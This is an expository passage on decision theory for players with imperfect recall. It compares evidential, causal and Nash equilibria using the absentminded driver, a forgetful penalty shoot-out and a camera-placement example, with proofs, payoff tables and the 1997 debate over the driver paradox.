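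Experiments on larger problems provide some indirect evidence. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms that search for CDT equilibria, which include every EDT equilibrium and often other strategies too. They tabulate six single-player problems in which Gurobi, a commercial solver, could confirm the optimum, and the algorithms reached it from random starting points in all six. The algorithms did less well on randomly generated problems. In one with about 35,000 nodes, they settled on strategies worth between 0.92 and 0.95, while Gurobi found one worth 1.00. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which their algorithms end up arbitrarily far below the optimum. The strategies that fell short may not all pass the stricter EDT test, so these results are better evidence of how far simple improvement methods get than of how common bad EDT equilibria are.

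### Information sets that play never reaches

A bad EDT equilibrium can also arise without forgetting. *Imperfect-Recall Games* includes a version of the two-move game in which the player remembers her first move. The payoffs are the same as before, but h1 and h2 now lie in separate information sets, A and B.

```
h0 {I1}:  left -> h1    right -> h2
h1 {A}:   left -> 1     right -> 0
h2 {B}:   left -> 0     right -> 2
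```

Suppose her strategy is to go left everywhere. She earns 1. If she switches to right at I1 and changes nothing else, she arrives at B, goes left and earns 0. If she switches to right only at A, she also earns 0. If she switches to right only at B, she still earns 1, because she never reaches B. Randomizing at just one of these points doesn't help either, so the strategy is an EDT equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because she would earn 2 by switching to right at both I1 and B.

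The plan to go left at B is a mistake, but it doesn't lower her payoff as long as she avoids B, and she has good reason to avoid B as long as she plans to go left there. Berker and colleagues compare this to the chicken and the egg. She need not plan to go left at B with certainty. If she would go right there with probability b, switching to right at I1 earns 2b, so going left at I1 and A is an EDT equilibrium whenever b is at most ½. If the payoff of 2 is replaced by M, b can be at most 1/M. The loss is therefore unbounded under perfect recall as well, although the probability that she would go right at B must shrink as M grows.

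Memory removes the equilibrium worth ⅔. If play reached both A and B, she would have to go left at A and right at B, but then going right at I1 would be strictly better than any mixture. So every EDT equilibrium of this version is worth either 2 or 1.

A Nash equilibrium can also include a poor choice at an information set that the player doesn't reach. But when testing for Nash equilibrium, she can correct that choice and change her route at the same time, so her own poor plan never lowers her utility. Under perfect recall, the two concepts would agree again if EDT equilibrium required sensible choices at unreached sets, as several of its refinements do.

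Remembering more can even create the problem. Berker and colleagues change the payoffs of the two-move game so that the player earns 1 for left and then left, a small ε for right and then left, and 0 whenever her second move is right. If she forgets her first move, she always reaches the second information set, where left is better whatever she did before. She should then start with left too, so the only EDT equilibrium is optimal. If she remembers her first move, there is another EDT equilibrium, in which she goes right and then left and earns ε. She doesn't start with left because she plans to go right afterwards, at an information set that she now never reaches. The forgetful player couldn't have such a plan, because she has only one rule for her second move and always uses it.

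The coincidence result for perfect recall also holds only for exact equilibria. If we allow a small error, it can fail when some set is reached with very small probability. In the game with sets A and B, suppose the player goes right at I1 with probability 0.01 and left at both later sets. Play then reaches every set with positive probability, and her utility is 0.99. The most she can gain by changing her play at one set is 0.02, by going right at B. Before any rescaling of the payoffs, this is an ε-EDT equilibrium for ε = 0.02, but it earns less than half of the optimum. The proof fails at step 2, where dividing by the probability of reaching B turns a gain of 0.02 into a gain of 2.

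### A condition that limits the loss

In all these examples, the player has to change two choices together to benefit from either change. If she could always make progress by improving one choice at a time, an EDT equilibrium could not be so bad. Berker and colleagues make this precise with a condition called smoothness, adapted from Tim Roughgarden's work on how much a group loses when its members each act for themselves. Their version replaces the group's members with one player's information sets.

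Consider a single-player game with n information sets and payoffs that are never negative, and let OPT be the ex ante utility of an optimal strategy. The game is smooth with constants λ and κ if there is a target strategy π* such that, for every strategy π,

(1/n) · Σ_I U(π[I→π*]) ≥ λ · OPT − κ · U(π).

Here π[I→π*] is the strategy that does what π* does at I and what π does everywhere else. The left side is the average utility of these strategies over all information sets I. The condition requires this average to be a decent share of the optimum, except where π is already good.

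The bound takes two lines. If π is an EDT equilibrium, none of these single moves raises its utility, so U(π) is at least as large as each term of the sum and therefore at least as large as the average:

U(π) ≥ (1/n) · Σ_I U(π[I→π*]) ≥ λ · OPT − κ · U(π).

Adding κ · U(π) to both ends and dividing by 1 + κ gives

U(π) ≥ λ/(1 + κ) · OPT.

The argument also works with absentmindedness, because an EDT deviation and a move to the target both change the action at every visit to an information set.

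We can apply this to the two-move game without memory, using as the target the strategy that goes right with probability ⅓ at both sets. If the player adopts it at either set, her utility is ⅔, whatever she does at the other. The average on the left side of the inequality is therefore always ⅔, which is one third of the optimum, so the game is smooth with λ = ⅓ and κ = 0. The bound guarantees at least ⅓ · 2 = ⅔, which is what the worst equilibrium earns. With M in place of 2, the same calculation gives λ = 1/(M + 1). The guarantee again equals the worst equilibrium's utility, but as a fraction of the optimum it approaches zero as M grows.

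The guarantee is useful only if the same constants hold across a class of games. Berker and colleagues describe such a class in their appendix, based on Adrian Vetta's "valid utility games". At each information set, the player picks some items from a common pool, and her payoff is the value V of everything she has picked. An extra item never lowers the value, and it adds less the more she already has, a property called submodularity. These games satisfy a slightly extended form of the condition with λ = κ = 1, so every EDT equilibrium gives her at least half of the optimal payoff.

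The extension lies in how one counts. Instead of the whole utility, each information set gets credit only for what its own pick adds to the others. Let a be the player's picks in an EDT equilibrium without randomization, a* an optimal set of picks, and a_−I the picks in a at all sets except I. Two facts follow from submodularity:

- The contributions V(a) − V(a_−I), summed over all the sets, come to at most V(a), because each item adds least when all the others are already there.
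- If we replace one pick at a time by its counterpart in a*, the contributions of the new picks sum to at least V(a*) − V(a).

In an EDT equilibrium, no replacement contributes more than the pick it replaces. The second sum is therefore no larger than the first, so V(a*) − V(a) ≤ V(a), which means V(a) is at least half of V(a*). If the picks are randomized, the same argument works with expectations taken of each inequality.

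An EDT equilibrium can be worth exactly half as much as the best plan. Suppose a player installs two cameras and forgets where she pointed the first before she installs the second. The first can cover the hall or the gate, and the second can cover the hall or a blank wall. Covering the hall or the gate is worth 1 each, and covering the same place twice adds nothing. The best plan is to point the first camera at the gate and the second at the hall, for a total of 2. But pointing the first at the hall and the second at the wall is an EDT equilibrium worth 1. Moving only the first camera to the gate gains the gate but loses the hall, and moving only the second to the hall adds nothing because the first already covers it.

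Overlapping cameras are substitutes, whereas the two right turns in the coordination game are complements, since neither is worth anything without the other. I think the most useful reading of the bound is that an EDT equilibrium can be very bad when a player's choices are complements, but much less bad when they are substitutes. Smoothness is less practical as a test for a single game, because one has to find a suitable target and check the inequality against every possible strategy.

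### Comparison by class of game

| Class of game | Is every EDT equilibrium a Nash equilibrium? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| One information set per player, with or without absentmindedness | Yes | Changing the action there changes the whole strategy |
| No play passes through two information sets of the same player | Yes | Utility is a sum with a separate term for each set |
| Perfect recall, and play reaches every information set | Yes | Backward proof from the last decisions |
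| Perfect recall, but play misses some information sets | Not always | Left everywhere earns 1, and the optimum is 2 |
| Imperfect recall without absentmindedness, several information sets | Not always, even if play reaches them all | The forgetful player's equilibria earn 2, 1 and ⅔ |
| Absentmindedness and several information sets | Not always | The game with utility 5LRX + RY has two inferior equilibria |
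| Smooth single-player games | Not always, but each earns at least λ/(1 + κ) of the optimum | The two cameras earn half |

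## Does an EDT equilibrium always exist?

Some games have no EDT equilibrium. With perfect recall, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and therefore an EDT equilibrium. With imperfect recall, a finite game may have no Nash equilibrium, but it still has an EDT equilibrium if it has only one player or if no player is absentminded.

### Games with one player

A single-player game always has an EDT equilibrium, even if the player is absentminded, because an optimal strategy always exists and every optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium.

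The same argument works for several players who all receive the same payoff. Some profile maximizes their common utility, and no player can raise it by changing her own strategy. If the players' interests conflict, the argument fails because there is no single quantity to maximize.

### Games without absentmindedness

The second guarantee comes from Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) points out that Nash's proof covers only mixed strategies, which don't suit forgetful players. But we can apply the theorem to the team game, in which a separate member controls each information set, and the Nash equilibria of the team game are the EDT equilibria of the original game.

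Without absentmindedness, a member acts at most once in any play, so her mixed strategy is a randomized action at her information set. With the others' choices fixed, her expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from her pure actions. The team game is therefore an ordinary finite game, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

This argument fails with absentmindedness. Nash's proof requires that if two randomized actions are both best replies, every mixture of them is also a best reply. This holds when a member's payoff is an average of the payoffs from her possible actions, weighted by her own probabilities. But if she may act several times in one play, her payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities, and two randomized actions can both be best replies while everything between them is worse.

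*Imperfect-Recall Games* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Without absentmindedness, the EDT and CDT equilibria of a game are the same profiles, and every game has a CDT equilibrium.

### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

A game can therefore have an EDT equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example of a finite game with no Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies. Lambert and colleagues credit Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder with an informal version of the point in 1999. *Imperfect-Recall Games* presents a variant of Wichardt's game as a football story.

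A shooter picks left or right before the whistle and picks again just before she kicks the ball, by which time she has forgotten her first pick. If the picks differ, she fails to score. If they match, she kicks to that side and scores unless the goalkeeper, who has seen neither pick, jumps the same way. She gets 3 for scoring and −1 otherwise. The game is zero-sum, so the goalkeeper loses whatever she gains.

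| Shooter's two picks | Keeper jumps left | Keeper jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | −1 | 3 |
| Right, right | 3 | −1 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 |

Let x and y be her probabilities of left at the first and second pick, and t his probability of jumping left. Scoring is worth 4 more than failing, so her expected payoff is

U = 4 · [xy(1 − t) + (1 − x)(1 − y)t] − 1,

where the square bracket is the probability that she scores.

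Suppose that this game had a Nash equilibrium. We can then put two bounds on what the shooter earns in it.

- *At least 1.* The keeper jumps away from one of the two sides with probability at least ½. If she picked that side both times, she would score at least half the time and earn at least 4 · ½ − 1 = 1. In a Nash equilibrium she can't gain by switching to this strategy, so she must already earn at least 1.
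- *At most 0.* She kicks left with probability xy and right with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these two numbers is x(1 − x) · y(1 − y), which is never more than ¼ · ¼, so the smaller of them is at most ¼. If the keeper jumped towards the likelier side, she would score with probability at most ¼ and earn at most 4 · ¼ − 1 = 0. He can't gain by switching either, so she must already earn at most 0.

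No number is both at least 1 and at most 0, so there is no Nash equilibrium.

If everyone randomizes 50/50, so that x = y = t = ½, her picks agree half the time, and the keeper then guesses wrong half the time. She scores with probability ¼ and earns 0. If she changes only x or only y, her picks still match with probability ½, and she still earns 0. The keeper gains nothing by favouring a side, because she kicks left and right equally often. The profile is therefore an EDT equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because she could earn 1 by going left at both picks.

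The game has two more EDT equilibria, and they are even worse for her. Suppose she picks left both times and the keeper jumps left. He blocks the shot, and she gets −1, the lowest payoff in the game. If she changes one pick, her picks differ and she still gets −1. Changing both would get her 3, but an EDT deviation doesn't allow that. The keeper can't do better either. The third equilibrium is the same, with right in place of left.

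### Two values that fail to meet

The two bounds in the proof are called the max-min value and the min-max value. The max-min value of a two-player zero-sum game is the most that the first player can guarantee herself if her opponent knows her strategy and replies as well as he can. The min-max value is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold her if she knows his strategy and replies as well as she can. (Knowing a strategy here means knowing its probabilities, not the results of the draws.) In the shoot-out, the max-min value is 0, which she can guarantee by randomizing 50/50 at each pick, and the min-max value is 1, to which he can hold her by randomizing 50/50 himself.

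*Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal. If they are equal, the players are in equilibrium when each uses a strategy that secures the common value. Her strategy guarantees her at least that value, and his keeps her from getting more, so neither can gain by switching.

For the other direction, take any profile, with utility U to the first player. Let g₁ be the most she could gain by switching, and g₂ the most her opponent could. Her best reply earns U + g₁, which is at least the min-max value. His best reply leaves her with U − g₂, which is at most the max-min value. Subtracting one from the other gives

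g₁ + g₂ ≥ min-max value − max-min value.

In a Nash equilibrium both gains are zero, so the values must be equal. In the shoot-out they differ by 1, so whatever strategies the players choose, at least one of them could gain ½ or more by switching strategy. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it doesn't even have an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below ⅛.

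With perfect recall, the two values are always equal. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, credit Kuhn with the result that if each player in such a zero-sum game uses a strategy that secures their max-min value, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that without perfect recall, it is computationally hard to decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists.

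### What a draw before the game would change

The shooter can close the gap if she may use a mixed strategy. Before the game she draws one of two plans, "left, then left" or "right, then right", each with probability ½, and follows it at both picks. Her picks then always agree, and she scores half the time whichever way the keeper jumps. This guarantees her an expected payoff of 1, which is also the lowest the keeper can hold her to. Her mixed strategy and the keeper's 50/50 jump form a Nash equilibrium.

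One can see the difference by writing a for the probability that she kicks left and b for the probability that she kicks right. With a mixed strategy she can achieve any pair with a + b ≤ 1. With a behavioral strategy she can achieve only the pairs with

√a + √b ≤ 1.

She can still always kick left (a = 1, b = 0) or always kick right (a = 0, b = 1), but she can't reach the point halfway between them, a = b = ½. The best she can do with equal probabilities is a = b = ¼, because her two picks disagree half the time and those shots are wasted.

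This remedy requires remembering a plan drawn earlier, so it suits two teammates who toss a coin in the dressing room better than a single forgetful shooter.

Čermák and colleagues explain more generally when forgetting leaves a game without a Nash equilibrium. They study "A-loss recall", in which a player loses information only by forgetting her own actions, as the shooter does. For two-player games of this kind without absentmindedness, they compare the original game with a second version in which the players forget nothing, made by splitting each information set only as far as necessary. The original game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the second version has one in which the player behaves the same way at all parts of each split set.

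In the shoot-out, the second pick splits into "after left" and "after right". A shooter who remembers her first pick can guarantee 1, and in equilibrium she must do so. This requires her to kick left and right with probability ½ each, so she has to pick left after left and right after right. She therefore behaves differently at the two parts, so the condition fails.

The result holds because forgetting removes some strategies but none of the pure deviations that can upset them. If a player switches to a fixed plan, such as "left, then left", she can infer her first pick from the plan, so forgetting it does not hurt her. The test for a Nash equilibrium is therefore as strict as it would be with perfect recall, but fewer strategies can pass it. With EDT equilibrium, the test also becomes easier, because a player can no longer change two picks at once.

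### A shoot-out with no EDT equilibrium

That relief depends on the shooter being able to tell her two picks apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* also describes an absentminded shooter, who doesn't know at either pick whether it is the first or the second. The payoffs stay the same, but both picks now belong to one information set, so she must go left with the same probability s at each.

An EDT deviation now changes both picks. Kicking left while the keeper jumps left is therefore no longer an equilibrium, since switching to right makes her kick right and score. The 50/50 equilibrium fails too, since switching to "always left" makes her picks always agree.

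To see that no other equilibrium takes their place, put x = y = s in the earlier formula and rearrange:

U = 4 · [(s − t)² + t(1 − t)] − 1.

She can influence only the term (s − t)², because the keeper chooses t. This term is the squared distance between her probability of left and his, and she wants it to be as large as possible. If he jumps left more than half the time, her best reply is s = 0, and if less than half the time, s = 1. At t = ½, both are best and everything in between is worse. Her utility is convex in s, meaning that its graph bends upwards, so it is highest at s = 0 or s = 1 and her best reply is always deterministic.

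The keeper, though, has an answer to each deterministic strategy:

- if she always goes left, he jumps left;
- if he jumps left, she always goes right;
- if she always goes right, he jumps right;
- if he jumps right, she always goes left.

Randomizing doesn't end the cycle, because she never wants to randomize, and he has a strict preference whenever she doesn't randomize. So the game has no EDT equilibrium. It has no Nash equilibrium either, because the two concepts coincide when each player has one information set.

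The max-min and min-max values are again 0 and 1. Every change of strategy is now an EDT deviation, so in every strategy profile some player can gain at least ½ by deviating. Approximate EDT equilibria with a small error therefore don't exist either.

Merging the two picks helped in the single-player coordination game, where it removed the inferior equilibria and left the optimal one. A single player has an optimal strategy, but a player facing an opponent may not, so removing the equilibria that depend on miscoordination may leave no equilibrium.

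Lambert and colleagues had already published a game of this kind in 2018, although they described it only as a game without a Nash equilibrium. An absentminded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or further along the highway. A camera at the second exit ensures that he catches her if she leaves there. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. If she continues with probability p at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

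p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This too is convex in p, so she either always continues or exits at once, and the policeman wants to be wherever she is going. The most she can guarantee herself is about 0.38, by continuing with probability 0.62, but the lowest payoff the policeman can hold her to is 0.5. Since each player has only one information set, there is no EDT equilibrium.

### How much the keeper must lose by blocking

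*Imperfect-Recall Games* also replaces the shooter's payoff of −1 for kicking left when the keeper jumps left with a variable λ. The absentminded shoot-out then has an EDT equilibrium exactly when λ is at least 3.

We can show this with the same cycle. Write b = (λ + 1)/4, which is 0 in the original game and 1 when λ = 3. Her utility becomes

U = 4 · [(1 + bt)s² − 2ts + t] − 1.

If 1 + bt is positive, the expression is again bowl-shaped in s, so her best reply is either to always go left or to always go right. If 1 + bt is zero or negative, which requires t to be positive, the expression falls steadily as s rises, so her best reply is to always go right. She therefore does not want to randomize in either case.

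In any equilibrium, she must therefore always go right or always go left. If she always goes right, the keeper jumps right, and she would rather go left. If she always goes left, the keeper loses λ by jumping left and 3 by jumping right.

- If λ is below 3, he jumps left. She would then get 3 instead of λ by going right, and the cycle starts again.
- If λ is 3 or more, he has no reason to jump left. She always goes left, he jumps right, and she earns 3. Neither can gain by switching, so this is an EDT equilibrium.

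When λ = 3, she earns the same from a left shot whether he jumps left or right. This threshold applies only to exact equilibria. When λ = 2.99, no exact EDT equilibrium exists, but if she always goes left and he jumps right, she can't gain by deviating and he can gain only 0.01 by jumping left. With the payoffs not rescaled, this profile is an ε-EDT equilibrium for ε = 0.01. In the original game, where λ = −1, he would gain 4 by jumping left.

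### Absentminded games that do have an equilibrium

Absentmindedness and a second player make it possible for a game to have no EDT equilibrium, but they don't guarantee it. The game with Alice and the investment bot has an EDT equilibrium even though the bot is absentminded. If Alice trusts the bot, its payoff is 3p − p². The graph of this payoff bends downwards, so it has a single highest point, and the bot's best replies don't jump from one extreme to the other as the shooter's do.

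A player can also sometimes avoid the part of the game that would otherwise rule out an EDT equilibrium. Suppose the absentminded shooter can first decline the penalty, in which case both players get 0. She declines, but plans to randomize 50/50 between the sides if she takes the kick, and the keeper plans to jump 50/50. If she accepted instead and kept the rest of her plan, her expected payoff would still be 0. Changing only how she picks a side, or how the keeper jumps, makes no difference because she never takes the kick. This profile is therefore an EDT equilibrium.

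This larger game still has no Nash equilibrium. She could earn at least 1 by accepting and always picking the side the keeper covers less, so she would have to earn at least 1 in any Nash equilibrium. But the keeper can hold her to 0 or less whenever she accepts, and she gets 0 when she declines. So an EDT equilibrium can exist without a Nash equilibrium even when a player is absentminded, as long as she has a second information set whose action she can treat as fixed.

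### The same profile under the causal rule

In the original absentminded shoot-out, without the option to decline and with λ = −1, the profile in which both players randomize 50/50 is a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium. Under CDT, the shooter considers changing her pick at one visit while her pick at the other stays 50/50. Whichever side she chooses, her other pick matches it half the time, and the keeper then jumps the wrong way half the time. She therefore still scores with probability ¼, and her expected payoff is still 0. The keeper is also indifferent, because the shooter kicks left and right equally often.

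This is an instance of a general result, which Lambert and colleagues proved: every finite game has a CDT equilibrium. But it is an odd place for the shooter to settle. Against a keeper who jumps 50/50, her utility is

U = 4(s − ½)²,

which is 0 at s = ½ and rises to 1 at either end. The causal calculation finds no gain because the curve is flat at s = ½, although that is its lowest point. Under the evidential rule, she would gain by moving in either direction.

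## What changes if a deviation happens only once?

In causal decision theory (CDT), a player evaluates a choice only by its effects. Acting differently on one visit to an information set doesn't cause her to act differently on other visits, so she treats her behavior on those visits as fixed. A CDT equilibrium is a profile in which no player gains from such a one-visit change.

### The absentminded driver

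The standard test case is Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who earns 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for passing both.

If she continues with probability p at each exit, her ex ante utility is

U(p) = 4p − 3p²,

with a slope of 4 − 6p. Her only Nash equilibrium, which is also her only EDT equilibrium, is p = ⅔, worth 4/3.

For the causal test, suppose she plans to continue with probability q and considers a change at a single visit. She doesn't know which exit she is at, so she adds up the effects of the change at the two exits, weighting each by the probability that her plan takes her there.

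| Where the change happens | Weight | Continuing pays | Exiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1 | 4(1 − q) + q | 0 |
| Second exit | q | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 4 − 2q | 4q |

If q is below ⅔, continuing has the higher total, so she would rather continue for certain on this visit. If q is above ⅔, she would rather exit. Only q = ⅔ leaves her with nothing to gain, so it is also the only CDT equilibrium. (The weights add up to 1 + q. Dividing by that sum turns the totals into expected payoffs under one rule for her beliefs, thirding, but doesn't change which action is better.)

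The difference between the two totals is 4 − 6q, which is the slope of her ex ante utility at q. The difference equals the slope in every game.

### Why a one-visit change gives the slope

Let I be an information set of player i, h a node in I, and ha the node that follows if she plays a at h. The weighted total for action a is

D_a(μ) = Σ_{h in I} P(h | μ) · U_i(μ | ha),

where U_i(μ | ha) is her expected payoff from ha onwards if everyone follows μ from there, including at any later visits to I. *Imperfect-Recall Games* defines her causal utility from switching to a randomized action α as

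U_CDT(α | μ, I) = U_i(μ) + Σ_a (α(a) − μ(a | I)) · D_a(μ).

The profile μ is a CDT equilibrium if this never exceeds U_i(μ), for any player, information set or randomized action.

D_a is the partial derivative of ex ante utility with respect to the probability of a at I. To see why, treat the action probabilities as separate variables and raise the probability of a by a small amount δ. The probability of a leaf z is a product, in which the probability of a appears once for each time the path to z takes a at I. Multiplying out the new product gives three kinds of term:

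- the old probability of z;
- for each node h in I where the path takes a, the term P(h | μ) · δ · P(z | μ, ha), in which play arrives at h as usual, takes a because of the change, and then carries on as usual;
- terms with δ² or higher powers, in which the change takes effect on two or more visits.

When we multiply by the payoffs and sum over the leaves, the terms with a single δ add up to δ · D_a(μ). If we then divide the total change by δ and let δ go to zero, the terms with higher powers of δ vanish, leaving D_a(μ). For the driver, U = 4ce + c², where c and e are the probabilities of continuing and exiting. The derivatives with respect to c and e are 4e + 2c and 4c, which equal the totals in the table when c = q and e = 1 − q.

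CDT equilibria are easy to check because causal utility is linear in α. No mixture can beat the best pure action, so testing the pure actions is enough. A profile is a CDT equilibrium if every action a player uses at an information set has the largest D_a there. At an information set that play never reaches, the derivatives D_a are all zero, so any action is allowed, as in an EDT equilibrium.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that the CDT equilibria of a single-player game are exactly the first-order points of the player's ex ante utility, meaning the strategies from which no small change raises utility to first order. A small change may affect several information sets at once, whereas the causal test covers only one set at a time. But to first order, the effect of a joint change is the sum of the effects of the changes at each set, so if none of these raises utility, the joint change doesn't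 either. With several players, each player's strategy has to be a first-order point given the others' strategies.

### Every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium

Suppose that μ is not a CDT equilibrium. Then at some information set I, some player has a randomized action α with a positive causal gain g. Let her move only a fraction t of the way from her current randomized action towards α, but at every visit to I. This is an EDT deviation, and her ex ante utility becomes

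U_i(μ) + g·t + terms in t² and higher powers.

For small enough t, the term g·t outweighs the rest, so her utility rises and μ is not an EDT equilibrium either. Therefore every EDT equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

This is a little surprising, because a one-visit deviation is not a behavioral strategy. The proof works because a slight change to the strategy at every visit rarely alters the action more than once in the same play, so its total effect is almost exactly the sum of the one-visit effects.

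Without absentmindedness, play passes through I at most once, so no terms in t² or higher appear. The causal and evidential calculations then give the same number for every deviation, and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. Causal reasoning doesn't help the player who goes left twice for a payoff of 1 when going right twice would earn her 2, because both calculations hold her choice at the other information set fixed.

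### Three exits separate the two concepts

On the highway with three exits, where only the third pays anything, ex ante utility is 6c²(1 − c). Its slope is

12c − 18c² = 6c(2 − 3c),

which is zero at c = 0 and at c = ⅔. At c = 1 the slope is −6, so a driver who always continues would gain by exiting once. The CDT equilibria are therefore "always exit", worth 0, and "continue with probability ⅔", worth 8/9. Only the second is an EDT equilibrium.

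A driver who plans to exit every time can only be at the first exit. If she continues just this once, she leaves at the second exit and still gets 0. She would have to continue twice to reach the third exit, but a one-time deviation changes only one of those choices. If she instead continued with probability c = 0.01 at each exit, her expected payoff would be about 0.0006. This gain requires her to continue twice, so it is of order c² and doesn't affect the slope of her expected payoff at c = 0.

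The "always exit" equilibrium is fragile, because if the driver sometimes continues by accident, c is slightly above 0, the slope is positive, and she would rather continue. Lambert and colleagues use this idea to define a stricter version of CDT equilibrium, which keeps only the profiles that are limits of CDT equilibria in games where every action must have some small minimum probability. "Always exit" fails this test. The absentminded shooter who randomizes 50/50 against a goalkeeper doing the same is at the lowest point of her utility curve, but she passes the test because both of her actions already have positive probability. Allowing for small mistakes therefore removes some bad CDT equilibria but not all.

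### A promise of n when the most one can get is 1

The slope can also exaggerate a gain. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a road with n identical exits, each worth 1, and a payoff of 0 at the end. A driver who plans to continue every time reaches all n exits and earns 0. Exiting at any one of them would pay 1, and each exit has a weight of 1, so her causal utility from exiting is n, even though no play of the game pays more than 1.

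The calculation counts the exit she could take at the first visit, the one she could take at the second, and so on, but she can leave the road only once. If she exits with probability t at every visit, her true ex ante utility is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ,

while the causal formula gives n·t. With ten exits and t = 0.01, these are 0.096 and 0.1, which is close. With t = 1, they are 1 and 10.

This exaggeration does no harm for exact equilibria, because only the sign of the gain matters, and the driver is right that she should exit. It matters for approximate equilibria, which also depend on the gain's size. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that the exaggeration is limited, since the absolute value of causal utility is at most twice the number of nodes in the tree times the largest absolute payoff.

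### Every game has a CDT equilibrium

Lambert and colleagues prove their existence theorem, which also covers the stricter condition, by splitting each player into agents. If play can pass through an information set three times, three agents share it. Chance secretly assigns each agent to a different visit, and each receives the player's payoff. No agent acts more than once, so absentmindedness disappears, and an agent's gain from changing her action is proportional to the player's gain from changing the action on a single visit.

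The driver's case has two agents, who earn 0 if both plan to exit and 1 if both plan to continue. If one plans to exit and the other to continue, they earn 0 or 4 depending on who comes first, for an average of 2. In one equilibrium, both continue with probability ⅔ and earn 4/3 on average. In others, one exits and the other continues, and they earn 2 on average. The driver can't use these last equilibria because she can't give herself different instructions at exits that look the same. The proof therefore has to show that there is an equilibrium in which all agents who share an information set use the same probabilities. Lambert and colleagues do this by adapting John Nash's argument that symmetric games have symmetric equilibria.

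*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a more direct proof without the agents. Let g_a be the causal gain from switching to the pure action a at I, so g_a = U_CDT(a | μ, I) − U_i(μ). Now adjust every probability at every information set by the rule

new probability of a = (μ(a | I) + max{0, g_a}) / (1 + Σ_b max{0, g_b}),

where b runs over all the actions at I. The rule shifts probability towards actions that promise a gain. A driver who continues with probability ½, for instance, has a causal gain of ½ from continuing and −½ from exiting. Her new probability of continuing is (½ + ½)/(1 + ½) = ⅔, so in this case a single step takes her to the equilibrium.

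The rule is a continuous map from the set of profiles to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one profile unchanged. At such a profile, no action can have a positive gain:

1. The gains at an information set average to zero under the player's current probabilities, so at least one action she uses has a gain of zero or less.
2. The rule adds nothing to the numerator for that action. Its probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1.
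3. The denominator is 1 only if none of the actions has a positive gain.

The unchanged profile is therefore a CDT equilibrium. The argument doesn't carry over to EDT equilibrium because the rule responds only to slopes. The rule also leaves "always exit" on the highway unchanged, although the driver could do better by changing her behavior at all the exits.

CDT equilibria are guaranteed to exist, but a player in one may be able to do better by changing her whole plan. This happens in the game between the absentminded driver and the policeman, which has no EDT equilibrium. In the CDT equilibrium that Lambert and colleagues calculate, the driver continues with probability about 0.62 at each exit, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. She escapes with probability 0.38, and changing her action at a single visit wouldn't improve her chances. But if she always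 left at the first exit, she would escape whenever he waited further along, which is about 55% of the time. The profile counts as an equilibrium only because the causal test is limited to one-visit changes.

### What does a forgetful player control?

Piccione and Rubinstein published the driver's problem in 1997, in a journal symposium with several replies. They presented it as a paradox, which is clearest if the driver can't randomize. When she plans her trip home at the bar, her best plan is to continue at every exit, for a payoff of 1. When she comes to an exit, she reasons that she is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now would give her an average payoff of 2. She wants to abandon her plan, although her preferences haven't changed and she always knew that she would come to an exit.

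Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict if she believes she can reset her behavior for this exit and any later one. Suppose her plan is to continue with probability ⅔ at each exit. When she reaches an exit, sticking to the plan is worth 8/5 to her, and switching to a probability of ⅓ is worth 9/5. But if she made that switch at every exit, her ex ante utility would fall from 4/3 to 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. In their view, the driver knows that the same reasoning applies at both exits, but she can coordinate her choices only at the planning stage. Because she controls only one visit, she has no reason to depart from ⅔.

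Itzhak Gilboa went further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), arguing that the model is at fault. He says that a properly formulated decision problem never has two nodes of one path in the same information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, a construction that Lambert and colleagues later generalized. In *More Absentmindedness* (1997), Lipman observed that Gilboa was making essentially the same argument as Aumann's group.

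In their reply to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept the one-visit assumption as the only correct one. They doubted that anyone would think of herself as two drivers, each taking the other's behavior as given, and pointed out that Gilboa's game has the extra equilibrium worth 2, a payoff the driver can't achieve. They also insisted that the version without randomizing matters, since a driver may have no coin to toss.

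I think that last point is stronger than the symposium made it. Limiting the driver's control to one visit doesn't help her if she can't randomize. If she plans to always continue, exiting once looks better, and if she plans to always exit, continuing once looks better, so neither plan is stable. Under the evidential rule, she compares always continuing, worth 1, with always exiting, worth 0, and keeps to her plan to continue.

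Joseph Halpern proposed a different way to reach ⅔, in which the driver reconsiders her plan only at the first exit and then follows the new plan throughout. In this example, that has the same effect as an EDT deviation, but she needs no evidence about the past because there are no earlier exits. Piccione and Rubinstein found the assumption that she reconsiders only once hard to justify. They asked why she could infer from wanting to change her plan that she is at the first exit, but infer nothing from being content with it.

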